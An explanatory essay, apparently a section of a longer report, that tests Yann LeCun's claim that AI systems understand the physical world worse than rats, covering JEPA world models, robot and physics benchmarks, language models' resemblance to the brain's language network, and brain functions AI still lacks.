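Machines are still worse than rats at acting in the physical world, at least outside the settings their makers have prepared for, but their ability to predict physical events varies. A recent language model can usually tell from a photograph whether a box near the edge of a table will fall, while most programs that generate video cannot. Yann LeCun's comparison with a rat combines several claims, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

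### What LeCun claims

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025. He now runs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), a Paris company that has raised more than $1 billion to build an alternative to language models. In an interview reported in The Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026), he ranked today's best AI systems below a laboratory rat at understanding the physical world and called language models "largely hopeless for robotics". But he considers language models superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

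LeCun's argument starts from what the models predict. A language model gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, which is feasible because the vocabulary is finite. Doing the same for video is not feasible because there are too many possible frames. A small colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible frames has about 473,000 digits. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun calls a probability distribution over all possible frames mathematically intractable.

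Most of the detail in a video also can't be predicted from earlier frames. When a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't determine what hangs on the next wall. A program trained to guess every pixel therefore produces a blurry average, as LeCun argued in a talk covered by The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

The counting argument is weaker than it seems. There are also far too many possible 1,000-word essays to list, but a language model can write one by choosing one word at a time. Video generators similarly produce one plausible continuation without listing the others. LeCun replies, in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), that these programs just invent plausible details. That may be harmless if they invent details such as the wallpaper but correctly show how a cup falls, which researchers can test.

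Another of his examples is a pen balanced on its tip. A toddler knows that it will fall but not which way, whereas a language model, he says, would pick one direction. But a language model can produce the sentence "It will fall, but nobody can say which way," so the example works better against video generators.

The last part of LeCun's argument is about planning. He thinks animals plan using what he calls a world model, which takes the current state of the world and an action an agent is considering, and predicts the resulting state. In April 2026, he told an audience at Brown University that almost no current AI agents can predict the results of their actions (Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026)).

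Other researchers use the term "world model" more loosely. O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, quotes Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, who says world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time", including how a garden looks from a new angle. A program that generates convincing video might count as a world model under her definition but not under LeCun's.

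Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, did not consider the idea new. He told Brodsky, in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, that AI has used world models since the 1950s. He added that a single, uniform model makes planning intractable, since nobody could plan a holiday as a sequence of 800 million muscle activations. People plan at many levels of detail, and LeCun agrees that machines will have to as well.

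### Why easy things are hard for machines

LeCun also appeals to Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist who made the early retina estimate. The paradox is that the skills people find easy are often the hardest for machines. Computers play chess and solve integrals, but there are no domestic robots, and no car can drive itself everywhere a person can.

The usual explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, so we do both without noticing how difficult they are. Chess and algebra are recent and we are bad at them, so a machine's success at them looks more impressive than it is.

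Another explanation is a shortage of data. The internet is full of text, but hardly anyone records the forces in a hand washing a cup. If that shortage is the main problem, robots could improve quickly once companies collect enough data. If the skills themselves are much more complicated, more recordings of the same kind may not be enough. We can't tell from the paradox which explanation is right.

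### Counting the data a child receives

LeCun's best-known argument compares the text that language models learn from with what a child sees. He puts all the public text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, and says that reading it would take a person about 400,000 years. That is about right for someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, on his account, has received a similar amount of data through the eyes:

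16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.7 million bytes a second ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

The two totals are equal at a rate of 1.7 million bytes a second. That rate is plausible because the two optic nerves have about a million fibres each, so each fibre would carry a little under one byte a second. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence.

But a byte from the eyes and a byte of text can teach very different amounts. A child who stares at a blank wall for one second receives as many bytes as almost three physics textbooks of 100,000 words each, and learns nothing about physics. According to The Next Web's account of the talk, video is redundant but contains a lot of information about how the world works. Redundancy may even help a network that learns by predicting one part of a scene from another, since it could not predict one from the other if they were unrelated.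 The byte count adds little to this argument, which is about the content of video.

People who are blind from birth also learn that cups fall and that doors are solid. According to Brodsky, LeCun's answer is that blind children get their data through touch, but he gives no figure for how much. If touch supplies much less data than sight, and blind children still learn the same basic facts, the amount of data can't be what matters most. Both blind and sighted children handle things, and LeCun himself describes eight-month-olds who throw toys from a high chair to watch them fall. These children are experimenting, which a network that only watches videos can't do.

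The byte count works even less well for a rat. Suppose a rat is awake for half of each day and its eyes send as much data as a person's, which is generous. By the age of two months, when it is nearly adult, it has received:

60 days × 12 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.7 million bytes a second ≈ 4.4 × 10¹² bytes

This is less than a twentieth of the text that LeCun attributes to the internet. So if a rat understands the physical world better than a language model does, the amount of data doesn't explain why. The rat's data may be better, partly because it can act and see what happens, or the rat may be born with much of what it needs. LeCun could accept either explanation, but neither depends on the comparison with a four-year-old.

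A large quantity of video does not produce a child's abilities either. V-JEPA 2, a network that LeCun helped to build at Meta, learned from more than a million hours of video, about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, states the obvious alternative in its title.

### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative to pixel prediction is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It trains two networks together. An encoder turns a piece of video into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a predictor estimates the representation of a missing piece.

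Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the procedure. A program cuts a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and removes some of them. The encoder converts the remaining blocks into representations. The predictor receives these along with the positions of the missing blocks, and calculates what the missing representations should be. A second encoder, which receives the complete clip, supplies the right answers:

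error = | predictor(encoder(clip with gaps)) − second encoder(complete clip) |

The program measures this error only for the missing blocks, and adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

A pixel predictor must predict the position of every blade of grass in a field. JEPA's encoder can leave the blades out of its representation, because including them would only increase the error. Training favors keeping the path of a ball rolling across the field, because JEPA's predictor can work it out.

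The encoder could leave out everything by producing the same numbers for every clip. The predictor would then always be right, but the network would have learned nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. To prevent it, V-JEPA 2 makes the second encoder a slowly changing average of the first, and never adjusts it to reduce the error. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a much smaller JEPA, with 15 million parameters, whose training penalises representations that don't spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

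A network trained this way can fill in gaps in a video, but it cannot predict the effects of actions. Assran and colleagues therefore kept the trained encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of video from a robot arm. The new predictor is a world model in LeCun's sense because it predicts the next representation from the current one, the arm's position and a proposed movement.

To set the robot a task, the researchers give it a photograph of the finished result. The program tries out 800 random movements in the world model and keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the photograph's representation. It then draws 800 more that resemble the best ones, and repeats this for ten rounds. In symbols, it looks for the movement a that minimises:

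| predicted state after a − goal state |

After the arm moves, the camera takes a new picture and the search starts again. Each movement requires about 16 seconds of calculation. A rat plans its paw movements far more quickly, though faster computers would shorten the delay.

### Picking up cups and boxes

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. On a second task, picking up an object and putting it somewhere else, it succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box. Octo, a robot program trained to imitate recorded movements, succeeded on that task in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which took four minutes to choose each movement and never moved either object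 to its destination.

The robot was better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, but for the longer task the researchers had given it two extra photographs, one of the arm holding the object and one of the object near its destination. They had also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that the original planner failed every time when it was given only a picture of the final result, without the extra photographs. Fetching an object often means first moving away from the goal, so a planner that tries to make each prediction look more like the final picture can get stuck. The researchers added another world model that predicts further ahead in larger steps, and used its predictions as intermediate goals. Russell had said that planning requires this kind of hierarchy.

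| System | Moving a cup | Moving a box | Drawers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| π0.5 | 68% | 36% | not reported |
| V-JEPA 2, original planner | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| V-JEPA 2, two levels of planning | 70% | 60% | 70% |

The result for π0.5 is awkward for LeCun. This program, from the company Physical Intelligence, builds on a language model that also takes in images, and its developers trained it further to control robots. With 50 trials per object, the difference between 68% and 70% with cups is one trial. JEPA did clearly better with boxes and, according to the paper, used about a seventy-seventh as much training data as the competing programs. The comparison is only rough, because π0.5 got its instructions in words and JEPA got a photograph. Still, it is enough to show that "largely hopeless" is too strong for systems built on language models, although LeCun could fairly say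 that much of π0.5's success came from the additional training on robot movements.

His view of pixel prediction also has counterexamples. *World Action Planner* (2026) describes a system that plans by generating pictures of what the robot's cameras would show. It put a can in a basket in 70% of 20 trials, and in 60% when the can was a colour missing from the model's tuning data. Dreamer, a world model from Google, learned partly by reconstructing pixels, and a version of it collected diamonds in Minecraft by planning with predicted futures.

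These cases count against LeCun's remark that generative models do not work in the real world at all, though Minecraft is much simpler than a kitchen and the can was a single easy task. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that predicting representations takes less computation and is often more useful for planning. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a study that found two key ingredients of JEPA's success, predicting representations and training on actions.

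JEPA has continued to improve in simulation. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained one network both to predict the results of actions and to suggest which actions to try. It reached the goal 93.5% of the time across ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. When the researchers moved the goal to 100 steps away on four of the tasks, it succeeded 46.2% of the time, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel. The new system therefore still fails more than half the time on tasks that are short by an animal's standards.

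The real robots in these experiments were arms on tables that moved a few objects within reach, a much simpler task than housework. According to the Daily Observer, humanoid robots have visibly improved each year, but training one to iron clothes or load a dishwasher reliably remains difficult and expensive. A rat can pick up an unfamiliar seed in an unfamiliar place without first being shown a photograph of the seed in its paws. The virtual rats described earlier move more naturally than the robot arms, but only inside a simulator.

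### Testing what the models expect

Some physical knowledge doesn't require handling objects. Psychologists study it in infants, who look longer at impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Researchers test networks similarly, treating prediction error as surprise. They show a network two matched videos, one possible and one impossible, and count its response as correct if it makes a larger error on the impossible one.

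V-JEPA networks do well on some of these tests, which is why LeCun says they can spot impossible events. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) summarises earlier results in which V-JEPA networks showed an understanding of intuitive physics, while models that generate pixels and language models with vision scored close to chance.

They do worse on IntPhys 2, a harder test with more realistic scenes and moving cameras. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) lists the principles the test covers: objects persist when hidden, keep their properties, move continuously and do not pass through one another.

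A network can also be right for the wrong reason. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured whether a network's error was larger at the place in the picture where the impossible event occurred. They trained one V-JEPA network on video from cameras worn by infants and young children and, early in its training, tested it on 150 pairs of videos. By the usual measure, which averages the error over the whole picture, it got 66 pairs right. In 19 of those, the error at the place of the impossible event indicated the wrong answer, so the right result came from something elsewhere in the scene.

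This network scored 66 out of 150, no better than a coin toss, so we can learn little about larger networks from its mistakes. But the researchers also tested two larger networks that had learned from millions of videos. These did fairly well on whether objects keep their properties, yet all the networks scored below 50% on whether a moving object keeps going in the same direction, which a rat has to get right when it chases a rolling pellet of food.

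### Will the box fall?

The clearest test of video generators is *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, November 2026), which uses 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one pair, for example, a box extends over the edge of a desk just far enough to fall in one picture, and not quite far enough in the other. A program gets credit for a pair only if it predicts both outcomes correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

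The best of 11 video generators scored 18.3%. That is worse than guessing, because the generators usually produce the same outcome for both pictures, so one must be wrong. Larger and newer generators, and those trained specifically for robotics, did little better. When the researchers told the best generator what was going to happen, its score rose to 73.7%, which means it could often draw the right outcome but couldn't predict it from the picture.

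The best video generator scored 31.3% on the half of the test that used realistic scenes. Gemini 4 Argon, a Google language model that also takes in images, scored 87.3% on the same half by answering in words. When it could write programs to measure distances in the picture, it scored 93.3%.

The result is good evidence for LeCun's view of pixel prediction and against his view of language models. A model that had learned only to arrange symbols, without connecting them to what they describe, should not be able to tell from a photograph whether a box will fall. The model gets the answer right, even if its method of measuring an overhang in pixels is nothing like an animal's sense of balance.

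The test has limits as evidence about rats. The language model answered a question about a still picture and was given a list of possible outcomes. On simulated scenes closest to the tipping point, it was right only 38% of the time when it answered without measuring. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, though Google also made the best video generator. The researchers did not test any JEPA network, so the results don't show whether LeCun's own approach would do better.

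Luo and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that language models perform near chance. The new test used more recent models, which may explain much of the difference. The tasks also differ. Unlike judging a box on a desk, recognising an impossible event in a video requires following objects over time.

No one has given the Flip Test to rats, and researchers using the Animal-AI arena have compared machines only with children. Rats constantly judge gaps and ledges, but they do it by jumping, in a fraction of a second. A language model may well be better than a rat at predicting whether a stack of books will collapse, but much worse at getting across it.

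### Driverless cars

The most successful machines in the physical world may be Waymo's driverless cars, which carry paying passengers in several US cities. Waymo has found that its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but this result deserves some caution because the company has an obvious interest in it.

A driverless car can't drive safely through a city without predicting, many times a minute, where cyclists, pedestrians and other cars are about to go, so not all machines are helpless in the physical world. If Waymo's analyses are right, these cars cope with city streets better than most people do. LeCun can fairly reply that they are specialised systems, not chatbots, and that his claim is about getting to general intelligence through language models. But he would then be giving up the broader claim that no machine copes with the physical world as well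 as an animal does.

Driverless cars may handle unusual situations less well than ordinary driving. For example, a car might try to drive around police cars that are holding back traffic from a road closed for construction. A low crash rate would not rule out such a mistake, because it mostly reflects ordinary driving, where a machine benefits from never being tired or drunk.

It is less clear that the mistake would show a poor understanding of the physical world. The car could judge every distance and speed correctly and still not understand what a line of police cars means. That meaning is a matter of human convention, and a rat would not understand it either.

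It is better to compare machines and rats by how much each can do outside its usual surroundings. Waymo chooses the cities where its cars operate and prepares the cars for those streets. LeCun's standard is a car that can drive anywhere a person can, and he is right that nobody has built one.

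## Which part of the human brain does a language model resemble?

A language model most resembles the brain's language network, a group of areas that handle words and sentences but do little or no reasoning. Models predict activity in those areas fairly well, although some early results overstated the match. However, current models also solve many problems that people solve with other parts of the brain, so "an artificial language area" no longer describes them well.

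### The language network

The language network lies on the outer side of the frontal and temporal lobes, in the left half of the brain in most people. It responds to speech, writing and sign language, and is also active when a person talks or types. *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) explains how researchers find it. They scan a person's brain while the person reads ordinary sentences, then strings of made-up words such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome", and look for the areas that respond more to the sentences. *Potential language-specific brain network identified* (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences) describes a method that finds the same network from the rise and fall of brain activity alone, even while the person rests or does a puzzle.

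Once researchers have found a person's language network, they can test what else it responds to. It shows little or no response to arithmetic, logic puzzles, computer code, music, or thinking about what someone else believes. Logic, mathematics and code instead use the multiple-demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult task, and thinking about other people's thoughts uses a separate network. The language network responds as strongly to a list of unrelated sentences as to a connected passage, so following a story must depend partly on other areas.

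Scans show which brain areas are active during a task, but not which ones the task needs. Aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, provides better evidence of that. People with the most severe form keep only a handful of words, yet some can still play chess, do sums and work out what caused what. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites new work with patients suggesting that logical reasoning doesn't depend on language either. Many other patients lose both language and reasoning, but this is weaker evidence because the areas are close together and a stroke can easily damage both.

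Some neuroscientists reject such a sharp boundary. They argue that language is spread widely through the brain, and that a region's function depends on the other regions it is working with. They may be right about language, since Fedorenko and her colleagues themselves think conversation draws on several networks. But the patients who play chess are hard to explain unless much thinking can happen without language.

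### Grammar before reasoning

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) applies this division to AI. It distinguishes formal competence, knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, using language to get things done in the world. Formal competence includes knowing that "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are", although "cabinet" is closer to the verb. Functional competence also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and social understanding.

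People often confuse language with thought. Mahowald and colleagues argued that a fluent program may be unable to think, and that a program that reasons badly may still have learned language. In their view, language models had mastered the rules of language first. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, could already write grammatical sentences that meant very little, such as "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics." Another model, trained on about as many words as a child might hear, scored 86% on a test of English grammar, compared with 89% for people.

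One of the paper's examples of failure involved sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics". Models recognised the construction, but when told that the syntax was better, they could have trouble concluding that the semantics was better too. The 2024 version of the paper described functional competence as "patchy" overall.

Much of that verdict is now out of date. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 46 short tasks. Average accuracy was 85% on language and 81% on physical reasoning, with formal and social reasoning in between, so the large gap between grammar and thought had gone. Models that can complete the long software projects described earlier must also make much harder inferences than the one about syntax. But short tasks are little evidence of how well a model keeps track of a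 long conversation, and *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) finds that models are still mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks.

The paper's explanation has lasted better than its examples. Mahowald and colleagues thought that predicting the next word was enough to learn grammar but not necessarily to learn to use language well. Developers have since added other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to problems. Still, a lot of reasoning can be learned from text. *Language and Thought* (2025), a philosophy paper, suggests that language may contain many of the abstractions that reasoning needs. It adds that people probably learn many of these, such as the idea of an object or a cause, without words.

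### How well models predict the language network

The best-known result is from 2021, when Martin Schrimpf and his colleagues used language models to predict brain activity. Some of their data came from scans and some from electrodes in people having brain surgery for epilepsy, according to the McGovern Institute's *Artificial intelligence sheds light on how the brain processes language* (2021). The best models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variation in brain responses to sentences, whereas the first vision networks had predicted about half. Models that were better at guessing the next word also matched the brain better, and they better predicted how long people took to read each part of a text.

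That figure depends on an easy test. One widely used set of recordings consists of short passages on 24 topics. If researchers split the sentences at random, the formula that converts a model's values into brain activity can practise on one sentence of a passage and then face the next sentence of the same passage. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, held back entire topics instead, and the models' scores fell by half. These scores are correlations, so halving one leaves only a quarter of the variation:

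(½)² = ¼

AlKhamissi and colleagues then followed eight models through training, using five sets of brain recordings. The models had between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their match with the language network rose sharply and peaked after about 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through training. Their grasp of grammar levelled off at about the same time. The models kept improving at questions about the world, social situations and physical objects, but that match stayed roughly the same.

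This is expected if the language network handles grammar and word meanings while other areas do the reasoning. It also means that higher scores on reasoning tests don't make a model more like the language network. Model size made no reliable difference once the researchers compared the same number of units from each model.

Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, did find a role for size, but they were asking a different question, which was whether models and brains go through similar steps in a similar order. They compared 17 models with brain signals from people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. Larger models, and models given more of the preceding text, came closer to the brain's sequence.

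Some researchers found that further training a model to follow instructions improved its match with the brain, and others found that it didn't. Models have also become too good at guessing words to match people closely. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) attributes this to models retaining more of their training data, and more of the text they have just read, than people do. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' study, as models improved, how hard each word was for them to predict stopped tracking how long people took to read it.

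### Brain areas outside the language network

Most studies use the same version of a model to predict every part of the brain. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made six specialised versions of each of three models, one each for the senses, space, numbers, reasoning, social life and abstract ideas. They made each version either by giving the model an instruction or by training it further on suitable text. They ranked the six versions by how well each predicted brain activity in people following stories or reading sentences.

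In the clearest case, the version that matched a brain region's speciality had an average rank of 1.94 out of six, compared with the 3.5 expected if specialising made no difference. The matching version beat chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and data set, although only 12 of these results were individually statistically significant. Instructions about zebra stripes and training on pirate English did not have the same effect.

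On average, the matching version ranked only 0.55 of a place better than chance. When the researchers shuffled the labels and chose the settings in the same way, the average was still 0.31, so part of the effect comes from picking the settings that worked best. The rest suggests that models trained on text hold some of the information that these other regions use, but it doesn't show that the models use it in the same way. A model and a region could match simply because a region that handles social life is more active when a story is about people, and a model told to concentrate on people gives those passages more weight.

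The most direct comparison with reasoning models, *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), used data from 32 people who had learned simple video games in a scanner by working out the rules as they played. Eight reasoning models played the same games from written descriptions of the screen. The best model solved 65% of the levels and people solved 75%, under somewhat different rules. Most models needed about as many moves as people to win a level for the first time. On later attempts, some models repeated their winning route move for move, even after noting that a shorter one existed.

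The models also predicted activity in frontal, parietal, motor and visual areas and in the striatum, about ten times as well as programs that had learned the games by reinforcement learning. But the best correlations, in the visual areas, were only 0.07 to 0.10, so the models explained at most 1% of the recorded variation. Some of the unexplained variation was noise, but the researchers couldn't tell how much because no two people played the same game in the same way. Similar studies of people listening to stories report correlations of about this size.

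The match between the models and the brain had little to do with reasoning. For this comparison, Botos and colleagues gave the models a description of what the player saw and recorded their internal values before they produced any output. Removing 90% of the earlier moves from the description hardly changed the result. The model that best predicted brain activity had 35 billion parameters and did so better than one about 20 times as large. The researchers conclude that the models represent the state of the game somewhat as people do, and that the brain activity involved in planning is still unexplained.

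*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models* compares effort instead of brain activity, and finds that people and models tend to work harder on the same problems. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which researchers found patterns that models share with the brains of people doing various tasks, then pushed the models' internal values in those directions. Accuracy on reasoning problems rose by up to 13 percentage points across ten models. If that result holds up, the shared patterns include something useful for reasoning, though they could still be a small part of what either system does.

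### When a match means less than it seems

A language model can partly predict activity in the brain's language network before it has been trained. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested models whose parameters still held random values, and these scored about half as well as trained models, even when whole topics were held out for testing. Averaging the values for all the words so far worked better than using the latest word alone. Much of the untrained models' score therefore comes from combining words over time, which a brain must do, but so must almost any program that reads text. Another common measure of similarity gave models nearly the same score for random strings of words as for the sentences people had read.

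Even the part of the match that comes from training has more than one explanation. Many neuroscientists think the brain constantly predicts what will happen next, and the success of models trained to predict words seems to support this view. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* suggests instead that predicting words may just be a good way to discover useful features of language. A brain could have learned the same features by some other method.

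*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports an attempt to test whether the resemblance matters. The researchers trained a model to match brain recordings less well while still predicting text, and it became worse at tasks involving grammar and meaning. They conclude that a model needs to be brain-like to be good at language. But brain recordings carry information about grammar and meaning, so training a model to discard whatever predicts the recordings may have removed information that the tasks required.

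Research on navigation provides the clearest warning. Grid cells, found next to the hippocampus, help an animal keep track of where it is. Each cell fires when the animal reaches any of a set of points arranged in a regular triangular pattern. Several teams had trained networks to work out their position from their speed and direction, found units that behaved like grid cells, and concluded that the pattern arises naturally from the task.

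Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, checked this in 2022 by training more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. A network passed if its estimate of its position was off by less than 10 centimetres. McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) gives the results: nearly 90% learned the task, but only about 10% of those had even one unit that looked like a grid cell. So almost 9,000 networks found their way around without any:

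11,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 8,900

Whether the pattern appeared depended on how the network had to report its position. Networks that gave ordinary coordinates did not develop grid cells. Grid cells appeared when the network reported through simulated place cells, which fire at particular locations, and only if the programmer gave those cells a specific and unrealistic response. Real place cells can respond to many locations. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the simulated ones more realistic, the networks still tracked their position, but the grid pattern disappeared. The spacing of the grid also depended on a number the programmer chose.

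The study suggests that researchers who know what they are looking for can produce a resemblance without meaning to. This problem is less serious for language models, because their developers were trying to predict text, not to match brain scans. But neuroscientists still choose which layer, units and measure to use, and AlKhamissi and colleagues' results show how much those choices matter.

### Is a language model an artificial language area?

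The argument for comparing language models to the brain's language network is that they are the best available models of it. That network, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* puts it, "is not the whole mind". In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) found a counterpart to the network in 18 language models. They adapted the test used to locate it in brain scans, looking for units that respond more to sentences than to a control. Disabling these units damaged performance on language tests far more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen units.

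If some units are especially important for language, others may do something else. Han and colleagues looked for these other units using pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated how much each unit contributed to the change in the answer and selected the top 0.1% for each task. Tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these units on average, and tasks of different kinds shared 3%. The researchers then interfered with the top units for one task and measured how much accuracy fell on the other tasks.

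| Units disabled | Loss on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

A model made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned correctly when its language units were disabled. When its physical reasoning units were disabled instead, it wrote good sentences but drew the wrong conclusions. Patients with aphasia differ in a similar way from patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, had a division between language and everything else but no clear divisions among the kinds of reasoning.

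The parallel with patients has limits. Disabling a thousandth of a model's units is much milder than the strokes that leave people with almost no words, and a model with no language could not read the question. The reasoning units are also in the same layers as many of the language units, and the effect for social reasoning is fairly small. An earlier study, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), found only partial separation between grammar and the wider uses of language.

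Even partial separation is evidence against the label, but the models' performance is stronger evidence. The brain's language network, working alone, would produce fluent sentences but fail at arithmetic. Han and colleagues' models did arithmetic, followed computer code and inferred people's emotions, all without tools. Some current models also take in images, and one did well at judging from a photograph whether a box would fall. Tool use is weaker evidence, since passing a sum to a calculator shows only that a model can call one when needed.

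The label "an artificial language area" is still reasonable if it means only that the resemblance in workings is best established for the brain's language network. Outside that network, the correlations are small or the effects slight, and neither Sourati and colleagues nor Botos and colleagues compared the brain with a model while it was reasoning. Fedorenko, in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), suggests using networks that have begun to reason to study how the brain's language system works with its systems for thought, which would make little sense if the networks contained only a language system. As a description of abilities, the label fits GPT-2 much better than it fits any leading model of 2026.

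## Which brain functions do current AI systems lack?

Current AI systems most clearly lack lifelong learning, the ability to keep learning from experience without losing what they learned before. They also have no hunger or other bodily drives, and only rough substitutes for curiosity. The evidence that they lack metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking, is weaker, and the evidence that they lack social understanding is weaker still. Published lists of missing functions are longer, partly because they include functions that few researchers have tried to build.

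### An inventory in three tiers

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents*, rated AI's progress on the functions of each main part of the brain. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, adapted the ratings into a list of 34 functions.

| Tier | Functions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 6 | Recognising objects and faces, understanding and producing language, reflexes |
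| Partly developed | 16 | Planning, logical reasoning, memory of events, attention, coordinating movement |
| Rarely explored | 12 | Lifelong learning, social reasoning, self-reflection, switching strategies, touch, control of heartbeat and breathing, drives |

The top tier describes how well systems perform, but the bottom tier describes how much work researchers have done. RealKM's *Advances & challenges in foundation agents* (2025), a reprint of the chapter that explains the original ratings, calls the three levels well-developed, partially developed and underexplored. *Toward General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes them as levels of "research maturity".

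This produces some odd placements. Heartbeat control is in the bottom tier because chatbots have no heart and nobody has had a reason to build it. Reflexes are in the top tier because engineers can easily make a robot arm pull back when it meets resistance. Hearing is also in the top tier because of speech recognition, although following one voice in a noisy room remains very hard for machines, according to the chapter. Logical reasoning shares the middle tier with coordinating movement, even though AI systems can solve research problems in mathematics and still can't reliably load a dishwasher.

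Memory of events also changes tier between the two versions, from the bottom in the original to the middle in the adaptation. The inventory is a useful checklist of what brains do, but a function's tier is poor evidence of how well a current system performs it.

### Why some functions lag behind

Mineault and colleagues think AI improves fastest where training data is plentiful and there is a clear way to score the results. Language models learn mainly from text, which records what people did but very little of the thinking that led to it. Someone who doubts an answer, checks it and finds a mistake may publish only the corrected version. A flash of insight happens once and leaves few traces, and people learn a lot about one another in private conversations. Mineault and colleagues call functions like these "cognitive dark matter", after the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its effects.

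The explanation fits AI's early success with photographs and text, but only part of it fits mathematics and software. Few people write down how they found a proof, so there is little data on this kind of thinking. Progress in these fields suggests that a model can learn a skill without records of people using it, as long as a computer can check the results. The ability to score results may therefore matter more than data. It would be hard to score, for example, whether someone comforted a friend well.

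One item on their list, weakness at abductive reasoning, already looks doubtful. Abductive reasoning means inferring a new explanation from observations, and they think models are weak at it because examples are so rare. But machines that solve open problems in mathematics must find ideas that nobody had written down. Explaining a strange laboratory result may require a different ability, so success in mathematics doesn't settle whether they are right.

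Mineault and colleagues propose collecting data about thinking as well as behaviour. Researchers could observe many people as they plan or guess what others believe, build a model of the mental steps that would explain their choices, and use it to generate training examples that include those steps. They could also track people's eyes or ask them to think aloud as they work. The most expensive option is to record their brain activity at the same time. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also proposes training models on human brain data. Mineault and colleagues would begin with about 500 hours of recordings, perhaps of people playing chess or Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate with and betray one another.

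Some evidence suggests this could work. Rewarding models for correct intermediate steps has improved their mathematics, and training on brain activity has helped some audio and video models do better on tests of meaning and social understanding. However, the vision networks described earlier became slightly worse at naming objects after they were trained on recordings from the visual cortex. AI could already name objects well, so this result may be weak evidence about the functions it performs badly. It is harder to know what to record. Existing large brain-imaging data sets mostly cover vision and language, and nobody knows how many hours of recordings a leading model would need.

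### What developers measure

If developers don't test a function, they may not notice that their models lack it. Mineault and colleagues gathered all 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported when they released Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. They had GPT-5.2 list the brain functions each benchmark was designed to test, then assigned the benchmark to the tier of the least developed function on its list.

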